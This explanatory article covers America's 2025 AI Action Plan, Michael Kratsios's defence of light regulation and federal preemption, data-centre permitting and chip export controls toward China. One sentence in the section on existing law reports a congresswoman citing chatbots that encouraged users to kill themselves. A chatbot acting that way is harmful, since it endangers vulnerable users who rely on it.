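# Michael Kratsios, Fox Business and America's AI Action Plan (July 2025)

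## What was the AI Action Plan, and what is known of the Fox Business interview?

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is a policy document on artificial intelligence that the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025. It sets out how the administration meant to keep the United States ahead of other countries in AI, especially China. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, gives its length as 28 pages, and the law firm Katten counts over 90 federal actions in it. The actions fall under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

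Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. His office led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, and he explained the plan on television and at events in Washington in the days after its release. One of these appearances was supposedly an interview on the cable channel Fox Business, but there is no public record of it.

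### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios has a degree in politics and worked in finance before entering government. He was chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). In 2019 he became chief technology officer, the president's top adviser on technology, and towards the end of the term he was also acting head of the Pentagon's research and engineering arm. Between Trump's two terms he was a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models.

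Trump picked Kratsios to lead OSTP in December 2024. Axios (2024) reported that he would also advise David Sacks, the investor Trump had made his "AI and crypto czar". The Senate confirmed Kratsios on 25 March 2025, by 74 votes to 25.

He still held the post in the autumn of 2026. The White House's list of OSTP news includes remarks he gave as director on 9 October, and Donovan (2026) gave him the same title on 2 November in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* No report of a departure had appeared by early December. In October, however, the White House's AI portfolio went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and recent official pages therefore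 use "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 plan has "AI".

### From the January order to the July release

The plan began with an executive order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. He had already revoked President Biden's main order on AI. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), and gave senior officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The deadline was 22 July, and the plan came out a day late, on 23 July.

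In February OSTP asked the public for suggestions. It received more than 10,000 comments, and the plan incorporates that feedback, according to a House Science Committee (2026) briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing. Universities, civil society groups and companies all took part. It is hard to tell how much each influenced the drafters, and the number of comments doesn't show this. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of release that the plan adopted many ideas voiced by technology lobbyists and by the Silicon Valley investors who backed Trump's 2024 campaign.

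Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which Chiang reproduces. Rubio signed as the president's national security adviser, which fits the plan's central premise that AI is a race between states. The administration's AI website gives the reasoning in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". This is supposed to bring economic and security benefits. Trump presented the plan at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race", and many summaries, including the House committee's, use the summit's name as the plan's title.

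### What is in the three pillars

The first pillar, "Accelerate AI Innovation", is the broadest. It has 15 groups of recommendations in the full text, which is reprinted in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The first group is about cutting regulation, but most cover other subjects. The plan argues that the slowness of large, established organisations to use existing AI models, particularly in healthcare, is a bigger obstacle for the country than any shortage of good models. Among other measures, it recommends "regulatory sandboxes", where companies and researchers can quickly try out AI tools with the support of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, provided they share their data and results.

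Much of the rest of the pillar is about what the government itself should buy, fund or study:

- Federal employees whose work would benefit should get access to the most capable language models, and training in how to use them.
- The Department of Labor should set up a research hub to track what AI does to jobs, and should pay for rapid retraining of people whose jobs it displaces.
- Science agencies should invest in automated laboratories, since predictions from an AI system are of little use if nobody can run enough experiments to test them.
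- The government should encourage open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download and modify them.

The same pillar also covers research into why AI systems behave as they do, the testing of models, and fake evidence in court.

America's AI Action Plan says in its second pillar, "Build American AI Infrastructure", that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. AI needs factories to make chips, data centres to run them and power stations to supply the data centres, and the plan says the American permit system makes it almost impossible to build these fast enough. It calls for quicker permits and federal land for data centres. It also aims to stop existing power plants from closing too early, get more out of the present transmission lines, and connect new energy sources, from geothermal wells to nuclear fusion. The pillar includes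 a training programme for electricians and for heating and cooling technicians. It also covers cybersecurity and how agencies should respond when an AI system fails.

The main proposal of the third pillar, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", is to sell allies the whole AI stack, meaning the hardware, models, software and applications that an AI service needs, together with American technical standards. The Department of Commerce would collect offers from groups of companies, and government bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help close the deals. America's AI Action Plan warns that leaving this demand unmet would be "an unforced error", because other countries would turn to America's rivals. The pillar's defensive measures include countering Chinese influence in international bodies such as the United Nations, assessing AI's risks to national security, and biosecurity.

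### What force the plan has

The AI Action Plan is not law, so a company cannot violate it. Its introduction describes the contents as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", and the law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), considered them mainly high-level. But Katten's summary presents the 90-odd items as actions the administration "will take in the coming weeks and months". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, files the plan as "enacted", though its entry notes that the document applies primarily to the government and not to private companies.

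The practical effect of a recommendation depends on its wording and on the powers of the agency it names. The Treasury can issue guidance by itself, so letting employers reimburse AI training tax-free requires little more than a decision. New regulations on access to federal data take longer because they need formal rule-making, although a 2018 law already requires them. Automated laboratories need funding, which Congress controls. Some items commit nobody to act. For example, America's AI Action Plan asks officials to "explore" a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands.

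Trump turned parts of the plan into binding instructions on the day it came out, by signing three executive orders:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the AI models that agencies buy
- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure"
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack"

These orders bind federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law or change an act of Congress. Kratsios acknowledged this the day after Trump's speech, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Science Chief*. "It's not executive branch action that's going to solve this problem," he said, adding that any solution would have to be able to pass Congress.

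### The Fox Business interview and the appearances on record

No recording, transcript or press report of a July 2025 Fox Business interview with Kratsios about the plan has been found. The exact date, programme, host, questions and answers are unknown.

The channel covered the plan. A listing of its technology coverage from Fox Business (2025), with dated items from 19 to 23 July, includes an interview with Sacks, who talked about the summit and about "three things to do to win the AI race". It also includes two reports by the correspondent Madison Alworth, one of which explained the plan's three pillars on *The Big Money Show*. Kratsios does not appear in the listing, but it stops on the day of the release, so he could have been interviewed later that week. An article on the channel's website, *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*, names him only as one of the officials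 who had described the three pillars.

Two other broadcasts could be confused with this interview. Kratsios spoke to Fox Business in May 2025, before the plan was released. Its sister channel, Fox News, also has an undated clip with a very similar title, *White House advisor unveils AI action plan for Congress*, in which he discusses a proposal to lawmakers on *The Sunday Briefing* for a single national AI standard in place of differing state rules.

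His other appearances in the week of the release and the week after are easier to place:

- **24 July:** a television interview with Scripps News
- **24 July:** the Consumer Technology Association, the trade group that runs the CES electronics show
- **24 July:** a conversation at the Meridian International Center, a diplomacy organisation in Washington, whose own page gives only the month
- **30 July:** a public discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank

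Of these, the CSIS event has the fullest record, a transcript titled *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). The think tank's president, John Hamre, welcomed Kratsios as a "recidivist" for returning to government.

### How Kratsios summed up the plan on television

The Scripps News interview is the closest available guide to how Kratsios made the case for the plan to a general audience. The Tulsa station KJRH carried a written version, *White House's AI plan aims to have the US 'out-innovating the rest'*, in which he discusses each pillar in order, in a few sentences.

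The first pillar was innovation. Kratsios said the country had to make sure that the next great discoveries in AI happened in the United States, so a lot of the effort went into "removing the regulatory red tape" that might limit its lead. The second pillar was infrastructure. He spoke of building data centres and the power to run them, so that the models could run on American soil, and conceded that "a lot of work needs to be done on the permitting side". He described the third pillar as "all about AI diplomacy". He wanted American models, computing power and chips to spread abroad and become "the gold standard for the rest of the world to use".

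His outline is fair but selective. Of the first pillar's 15 groups of recommendations, it includes only the one about red tape, leaving out retraining, open-weight models and research into how AI systems work. He describes the third pillar, which has "security" in its name, as being about selling things. The outline also doesn't mention China, the rival that the plan refers to repeatedly. Some of these omissions may be due to editing, since KJRH printed three quotations from a longer video, but those are the quotations in which he describes what each pillar is for.

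Kratsios seems to have given a more specialised audience a wider account on the same day. Meridian International Center's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) mentions training in AI skills and says that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. It lists ways the administration hoped to earn that trust, including better testing of models and sharing information about security flaws. This is the organiser's summary, so it is hard to know how much weight Kratsios himself gave to each point. His pitch on exports was much the same as the one he made on television, which was to offer other countries a compelling product that was easy to put to use and adaptable to their different needs.

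## Why did Kratsios want fewer rules for AI?

Kratsios believed that early rules hold back useful AI products, and that rules that differ from state to state protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. He argued this at length in two congressional hearings after the plan came out. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) is the official record of the first, held in the Senate on 10 September 2025. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) contains the text of the second, held in the House on 14 January 2026.

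### The argument, step by step

New products often fit badly with existing rules. At the Senate hearing, Kratsios gave the example of commercial drones. The first Trump administration set up a pilot programme, in effect a regulatory sandbox, that let companies fly drones in real conditions. According to Kratsios, this gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the data it needed for a new rule on flying drones beyond the operator's line of sight. On this view, companies should try the product first, and regulators should write the rule once they have seen what goes wrong. Regulators who write the rule first have to guess at the risks, and a bad guess can keep a useful product off the market.

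In January he applied the same thinking to much more speculative risks. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how policymakers should prepare for AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios said the government should fund research on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" could do more harm than good. The drone example doesn't carry over easily to Whitesides's question, which was about "the future of the human race". Drone trials are small, so regulators can learn from a crash without much damage.

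"A patchwork of State regulations is anti-innovation," Kratsios told the senators. An AI company that sells online has customers in many states, so it has to work out which laws apply to it and then either build different versions of its product or follow the strictest law everywhere. Much of this cost is fixed. A lawyer needs about as long to read a new statute for a firm of ten people as for a firm of ten thousand, so the small firm pays far more relative to its income. Kratsios therefore argued that the patchwork gives more power to big companies with "armies of lawyers". He repeated the point in January, citing his own experience with start-ups, and said that making entrepreneurs comply with "50 different sets of AI rules" would work against innovation.

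Fewer new rules would still leave AI products regulated, because many laws already cover them. Kratsios wanted regulation to depend on how the technology is used. The Food and Drug Administration would continue to regulate medical diagnostics, the Department of Transportation self-driving cars, and the FAA drones. In a written answer after the Senate hearing, he added that the authorities can pursue fraud committed with AI just as they pursue fraud by email or telephone. He cited the European Union's AI Act as an example to avoid, calling it a mistaken attempt at a single set of rules for every use.

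Kratsios did accept some new laws, including a narrow one against a harm that had already appeared. He praised the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes social media platforms remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

Kratsios's argument is probably weakest where it relies on existing law, since some harms don't belong to any one industry. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, pointed out that people need to be able to recognise AI-generated content wherever they meet it. Kratsios agreed that this mattered, but he offered research funding rather than a rule. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, brought up chatbots that had encouraged users to kill themselves. No agency obviously oversees general-purpose chatbots the way the FAA oversees aviation.

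The underlying reason was the race with China. Kratsios told both hearings that the United States had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close by 2024. A delay matters more when the lead is smaller. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI czar, made the same argument on Fox Business in June 2026. He put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

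### What the plan could do about federal and state rules

The plan's passage on red tape, reprinted in AGORA, contains five recommendations. They are stronger on federal rules, which the administration partly controls, than on the state laws that Kratsios complained about most.

America's AI Action Plan directed Kratsios's office, OSTP, to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and then to work with the agencies concerned on "appropriate action". OSTP published the request for information in September 2025. The responses could show the White House where companies saw obstacles, but OSTP cannot repeal another agency's rules. Such a request also mostly attracts people with complaints, so the answers are a better guide to the burdens rules impose than to the harms they prevent.

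The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had the wider task of working with every agency to find and then revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hindered AI, including regulations, guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements. It could not change Acts of Congress. Regulations would take the longest to change because the public must have a chance to comment, as Kratsios acknowledged when a senator asked him about water rules for data centres.

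**State laws and federal money.** OMB was also to work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding so that they would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding it. The agencies could limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. A state could therefore lose federal money because of an AI law, though the law would stay in force. The plan also said that the government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent" laws, but it did not define "prudent".

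At the Senate hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which laws were prudent. Kratsios said that was up to the heads of the departments that award the money. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose funds over its laws against AI-enabled sexual exploitation and political deepfakes. Kratsios replied that he had no control over agency budgets. A state legislator could not have known from these answers which laws would put funding at risk, and that uncertainty might discourage some states from legislating even if no agency ever withheld money.

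The Federal Communications Commission was to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. At most, the evaluation could support a later claim that federal communications law overrides a particular state law; it could not override a law by itself. That claim would be hard to make about a state law that has little to do with communications.

The plan called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened under Biden, to make sure that none relied on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The review also covered the commission's past orders and settlements, and court injunctions. The FTC can drop its own investigations, but it has to ask a court to lift an injunction. This recommendation is in tension with the rest of Kratsios's case, which relies on existing law to deal with most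 harms from AI. Somebody has to enforce that law, and the FTC is one of the main federal bodies that enforce consumer protection law.

### The dispute over state laws, July 2025 to January 2026

Only Congress could give the administration the limits on state AI laws that it wanted. In July 2025, shortly before the plan came out, the Senate removed a proposed moratorium on those laws from H.R. 1, that summer's large budget bill. Kratsios fairly described his position when he said on 24 July that executive action would not solve the problem.

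At the September hearing, Kratsios explained how he hoped to achieve this. His model was Trump's first executive order on AI, signed in February 2019, much of which Congress wrote into law the following year. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, asked whether the administration supported preempting state laws such as those in California and Colorado. Kratsios first said his side looked at this closely. Cruz then cited Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which he said made technology companies report users whose AI might affect some groups worse than others. Kratsios called this "a very good example of why we need to do preemption".

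Cruz used the hearing to present the SANDBOX Act, a bill based on the plan's idea of regulatory sandboxes. A company could ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation that stood in its way. The government could do so for two years, under a written agreement setting out what the company must do to reduce risks to health and consumers. All other laws would still apply.

Kratsios supported the idea and said he was keen to help make it law, but it was less clear who would run the programme. Cruz wanted it inside OSTP. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether an AI czar would be "waving a wand" over individual cases, Kratsios told her that the agencies would make the decisions. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, which had just opened its own AI sandbox, doubted that OSTP was the right place for a federal one. The bill dealt with federal regulation,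 so it would not have changed the patchwork of state rules.

With no statute expected soon, Trump again used executive power. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some funding from BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. The Department of Commerce had to list burdensome state laws, The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026) reports.

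The order's use of broadband grants went beyond the plan, which had covered only AI-related funding. Broadband grants give the government much more leverage, and they have little to do with AI. But Trump also told Kratsios and Sacks to prepare legislation, effectively admitting that the order could not settle the matter. Kratsios said in January that their proposal would leave alone three kinds of otherwise lawful state action: child safety protections, computing and data infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI.

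The House hearing took place a month after the order. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired it, argued for a federal "lane" and a state "lane". Congress would first define what counts as interstate commerce and reserve that for itself, and the states could experiment with the rest. Lofgren called the order unconstitutional. She cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had said that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. She also cited a letter in which 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed hasty preemption. The division did not simply follow party lines, since Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, worried about what a moratorium would do to states like his own, which has an AI office and a sandbox.

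### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. As of late November, the Justice Department's task force and the other federal efforts described by Broadband Breakfast had not produced a court ruling overriding them.

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that by June the administration was offering to help pass federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and AI copies of people's likenesses if Congress would block state AI laws. Free speech groups objected to the deal.

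Meanwhile, the FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado's governor had already signed a lighter replacement for the state's 2024 act on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the 2024 act. It is unclear how much the lawsuits influenced the change. Elsewhere the pressure seems to have had little effect, since by mid-June state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count cited by The News International.

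The main proposal in Congress came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from a broader package, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors.

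The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for businesses and people who use AI. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor.

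The November elections have changed the prospects again, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard is possible. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which a federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. This would create a national standard but not the uniformity Kratsios wanted from it, because companies would still have to follow stricter state laws.

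### Objections and replies

Many of Kratsios's critics don't defend every state law. Lofgren said that some of California's AI bills had gone too far and that the governor was right to veto them. She objected that Washington wanted to stop the states from protecting people while passing nothing itself. Republicans have made similar points. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told Kratsios that states had stepped in because Congress had proved incapable of protecting creative work, and that she had spent 13 years trying to pass an online privacy law.

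Obernolte replied that the federal government should go first, so that everyone knows where the states' share begins. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it depends on Congress going first, which it has not done in the seventeen months since the Senate dropped the moratorium. The critics' point is therefore stronger now than when Kratsios first testified.

Another objection is that the president is exceeding his authority. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Lofgren objected that, under the December order, the administration would decide which laws were too burdensome and redirect billions of dollars on that basis, without Congress. When Obernolte raised the subject again, Kratsios explained why a patchwork is bad for start-ups and which state laws the proposed legislation would spare, neither of which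 settles whether the president has the legal authority. The plan had been more limited, asking agencies to weigh state laws only as far as "applicable law" allowed.

The evidence on compliance costs is thin. When Cruz and Obernolte asked Kratsios about state laws, he gave no figure for these costs and relied on his experience in Silicon Valley. The 50 in "50 different sets of AI rules" is the number of states, and it doesn't show how many laws apply to a typical start-up or what it spends on following them. The reasoning about fixed costs is sound, but without numbers nobody can say whether the burden is a nuisance or enough to make start-ups close.

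Some critics might also ask why some leaders of big companies are paying to get rid of the patchwork if it helps their companies. OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that campaigns for preemption, according to Stan (2026) in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Kratsios could still be right, since a large company can dislike a cost that hurts its smaller rivals even more. But start-ups would not be the only ones to gain from preemption.

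The start-up argument is also much weaker for some laws than for others. The FRONTIER Act's requirements would vary with the developer's size, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, said it was aimed at only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A state could write its law the same way. Big developers might still object to following several such laws at once, but they already have lawyers to help them comply.

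## How were data centres and exports supposed to beat China?

The Trump administration wanted to beat China by building more computing capacity at home and by selling American AI abroad before Chinese companies could sell theirs. More electricity and faster permits would let companies open data centres sooner. The extra computing capacity could help developers train better models and serve more users. Foreign governments and businesses would then build their own services on American chips and models, which would make it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier later.

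In construction, "winning" means having the most computing capacity; in research, the best models; and in exports, the largest market share. The administration also wanted a military advantage, so it intended to keep the best chips out of China. The White House's online summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, combines these goals, promising "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". In practice they can conflict. A chip sold to a Chinese company adds to Nvidia's market share but may also help the Chinese armed forces. A country with the best models can still lose customers to a rival with cheaper ones.

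### Faster permits and more power

At the CSIS event on 30 July 2025, the think tank's AI researcher, Greg Allen, asked Kratsios how he would know whether the country was building fast enough. Kratsios said he would probably track the time between a company's first application and "shovels in the ground".

Trump's permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, was supposed to shorten that time. It applies to AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to the power lines, chip factories and other infrastructure they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if any of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power equipment, but not wind or solar.

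The order has several ways of speeding up a qualifying project:

- Agencies create categorical exclusions, which exempt a class of projects from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act. They had ten days to list existing exclusions that other agencies could borrow.
- Federal loans and grants normally don't trigger an environmental review if they cover less than half of a project's cost.
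- The Departments of the Interior and Energy offer sites on federal land, and the Pentagon can lease land on military bases.
- Projects can enter FAST-41, a federal process that publishes a timetable for a project's permits.
- Wildlife officials assess common construction work for the next ten years together, rather than project by project.

These measures matter most where the federal government has authority over a project. If a data centre is on private land and needs no federal money or permit, it doesn't go through a federal environmental review. Its developer still has to satisfy local planners and get a grid connection, and the order does little to help with either.

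The plan's text in AGORA has some ideas that could help the grid sooner than new power stations would. Grid operators could draw on backup generators when demand peaks, and large customers such as data centres could cut their consumption at critical moments. The plan also proposes changing power markets so that investors earn more from supplies that keep the grid stable. But it presents much of this as something the country should "explore" or "investigate".

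Kratsios also worried about labour, telling CSIS that the head of a company building Stargate, a huge data centre project in Texas, was flying in electricians from more than 40 states. At CES in January 2026, he called infrastructure the primary constraint on AI growth, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Science Office Outlines Strategy to Win AI Race* (2026).

The order set no target for permit times or gigawatts built, so there is no official standard for judging it. More construction by late 2026 would not prove that the order had worked, because the technology giants would have built a great deal anyway. Allen pointed out at the CSIS event that a few of them were already looking to invest $320 billion. Kratsios's own measure, the time to get a permit, is a better test because the government controls permitting.

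### Electricity bills and the environment

Data centres can raise household electricity bills in two ways. If they connect to the grid faster than new power stations open, everyone competes for the same supply and the price goes up. Utilities also have to pay for new lines and substations, and they may recover some of that cost from ordinary customers.

The administration's answer is to increase the supply of electricity. In the plan, it promises an "affordable power grid for all Americans" and opposes closing power stations early. This could work in the long run, but building a nuclear plant takes much longer than building a data centre. The White House seems to have accepted that supply would not grow on its own. Broadband Breakfast reported that the White House joined state governors in pressing the operator of the mid-Atlantic grid to have technology companies bid on contracts for new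 power plants. Such contracts would move some of the cost from households to the companies that need the power.

The environmental objection is that the order weakens several protections. It directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits by changing rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and toxic substance laws. Keeping old coal plants open increases pollution, and a categorical exclusion removes the detailed review from which neighbours might learn how much water a data centre will use.

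The order limits exclusions to actions that "normally do not have a significant effect on the human environment", which is also the legal test. That test is reasonable for laying a cable or putting up a small building, but much harder to apply to a site that uses more than 100 megawatts. The order lets agencies justify a new exclusion on "any sufficient basis", so the strength of this limit depends heavily on how strictly they read the test.

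### Selling the whole stack

Kratsios traced the export programme to his time in the first Trump administration, when he tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He thought Western equipment was better, but Huawei had an attractive package to offer and the United States did not.

Allen asked why American companies needed government help when "the line is out the door" for their products. Kratsios replied that a large American company employs people to compare cloud providers and play them off against each other. A technology minister abroad usually doesn't do this for a living and may have only a vague idea of what AI could do for the country. He said a ready-made package would make the choice easier. He also wanted the government's development banks, which are used to financing ports and aircraft, to learn to finance AI.

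*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that set up the export programme, gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start it. Each group of companies must offer data systems and security measures as well as the rest of the AI stack. It must also name the countries it wants to sell to and explain who will own and run the data centres. The best offers get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

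Kratsios worried about the data a Chinese stack would handle. He expected governments to feed tax and health records into AI models, and said it would be "a huge problem" if the model came from somewhere other than America. But a minister in Brazil or India could have the same worry about an American model. Customers can also mix suppliers, for example by running a free Chinese model on American chips, which would give Nvidia a sale but not the American model developers.

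### "Promote and protect"

Before the plan came out, Kratsios told Fox News that the strategy was to "promote and protect". The government would promote American AI at home and among friendly countries, and protect the technology China most needed to catch up. He singled out high-end chips for training models and the machines that make them.

At CSIS, Kratsios said the "highest-end semiconductors" should stay out of China. He called the first Trump administration's restrictions on chip-making machines one of its strongest and most effective actions. The plan would extend these controls to the machines' components. Many foreign-made machines contain American parts, which can give Washington a legal basis for restricting exports of the whole machine.

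He was more relaxed about how Chinese companies use chips in data centres elsewhere. He was "probably not" worried about small-scale inference (running a finished model) for "some Chinese app". He worried about large training runs for sophisticated models, which he argued are easy to spot because few customers place multibillion-dollar orders for computing. He therefore proposed monitoring the size of training runs and having data centre operators carry out strict "know your customer" checks to establish who is renting their machines.

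The distinction is sensible but has become less clear as developers increasingly train models on large amounts of output from other models, which takes a huge amount of inference. A customer could also split a large job among several data centres. The checks depend on an operator who cooperates with the United States, so they are of little use once a chip is inside China.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fit within American export limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Critics in both parties feared that the chips would help the Chinese military, according to Nextgov's *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security*. An Nvidia spokesperson called such criticism "misguided" and inconsistent with the AI Action Plan. Kratsios said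 the decision to resume sales was "not a free-for-all", because every sale would still need a licence.

Both sides could find support in the plan, which calls for denying advanced computing to "foreign adversaries" but also treats the spread of American technology as a source of power. The term "highest-end" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because fewer of the chips already on sale qualify each time Nvidia releases a better one.

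### Chip sales to China since the plan

Later in 2025 the administration approved sales of a version of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but not Nvidia's best chip. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

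According to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. China was also restricting purchases. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, by 21 August it had approved, case by case, the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

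Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). But on 17 November Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping them.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had argued in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". His opponents wanted to deprive Chinese developers of computing power. Events have since complicated both arguments. James found that Chinese-made chips were taking over China's market, so American sales had not made the country dependent on Nvidia. But Chinese companies still spent billions on American chips when they could get them, which suggests that Chinese chips were not good enough or that there were too few of them.

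### Smuggling and rented chips

Kratsios played down chip smuggling in July 2025. He told CSIS that the physical movement of chips "probably gets more airtime than it probably should", because the machines sit in racks that weigh tons and an inspector can count them. Sacks had similarly said the month before that racks "don't walk out doors", in a speech quoted by PC Gamer.

This was a poor guide to the problem. Allen had just mentioned a Financial Times report of more than a billion dollars' worth of smuggled Nvidia chips that year. The Commerce Department had also been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, a month before Kratsios spoke. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

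On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers, so it cannot control where every machine ends up (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)). Smugglers therefore don't need to remove a rack from a data centre if they can divert it on the way there. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026)).

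Two weeks earlier, the administration had acted against chip rental, which lets Chinese companies use chips without breaking a ban on shipments. The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s would reach the threshold.

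ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their users. Kratsios had proposed similar customer checks sixteen months earlier. But 760 chips is far fewer than a multibillion-dollar training run would use, so the rule covers much smaller customers than the ones he said he feared.

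The rule also makes "promote" and "protect" harder to combine. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling, but exempts many American-owned data centres. Some of these countries are obvious customers for an American AI package. If licences take months, a Chinese supplier has more time to make an offer.

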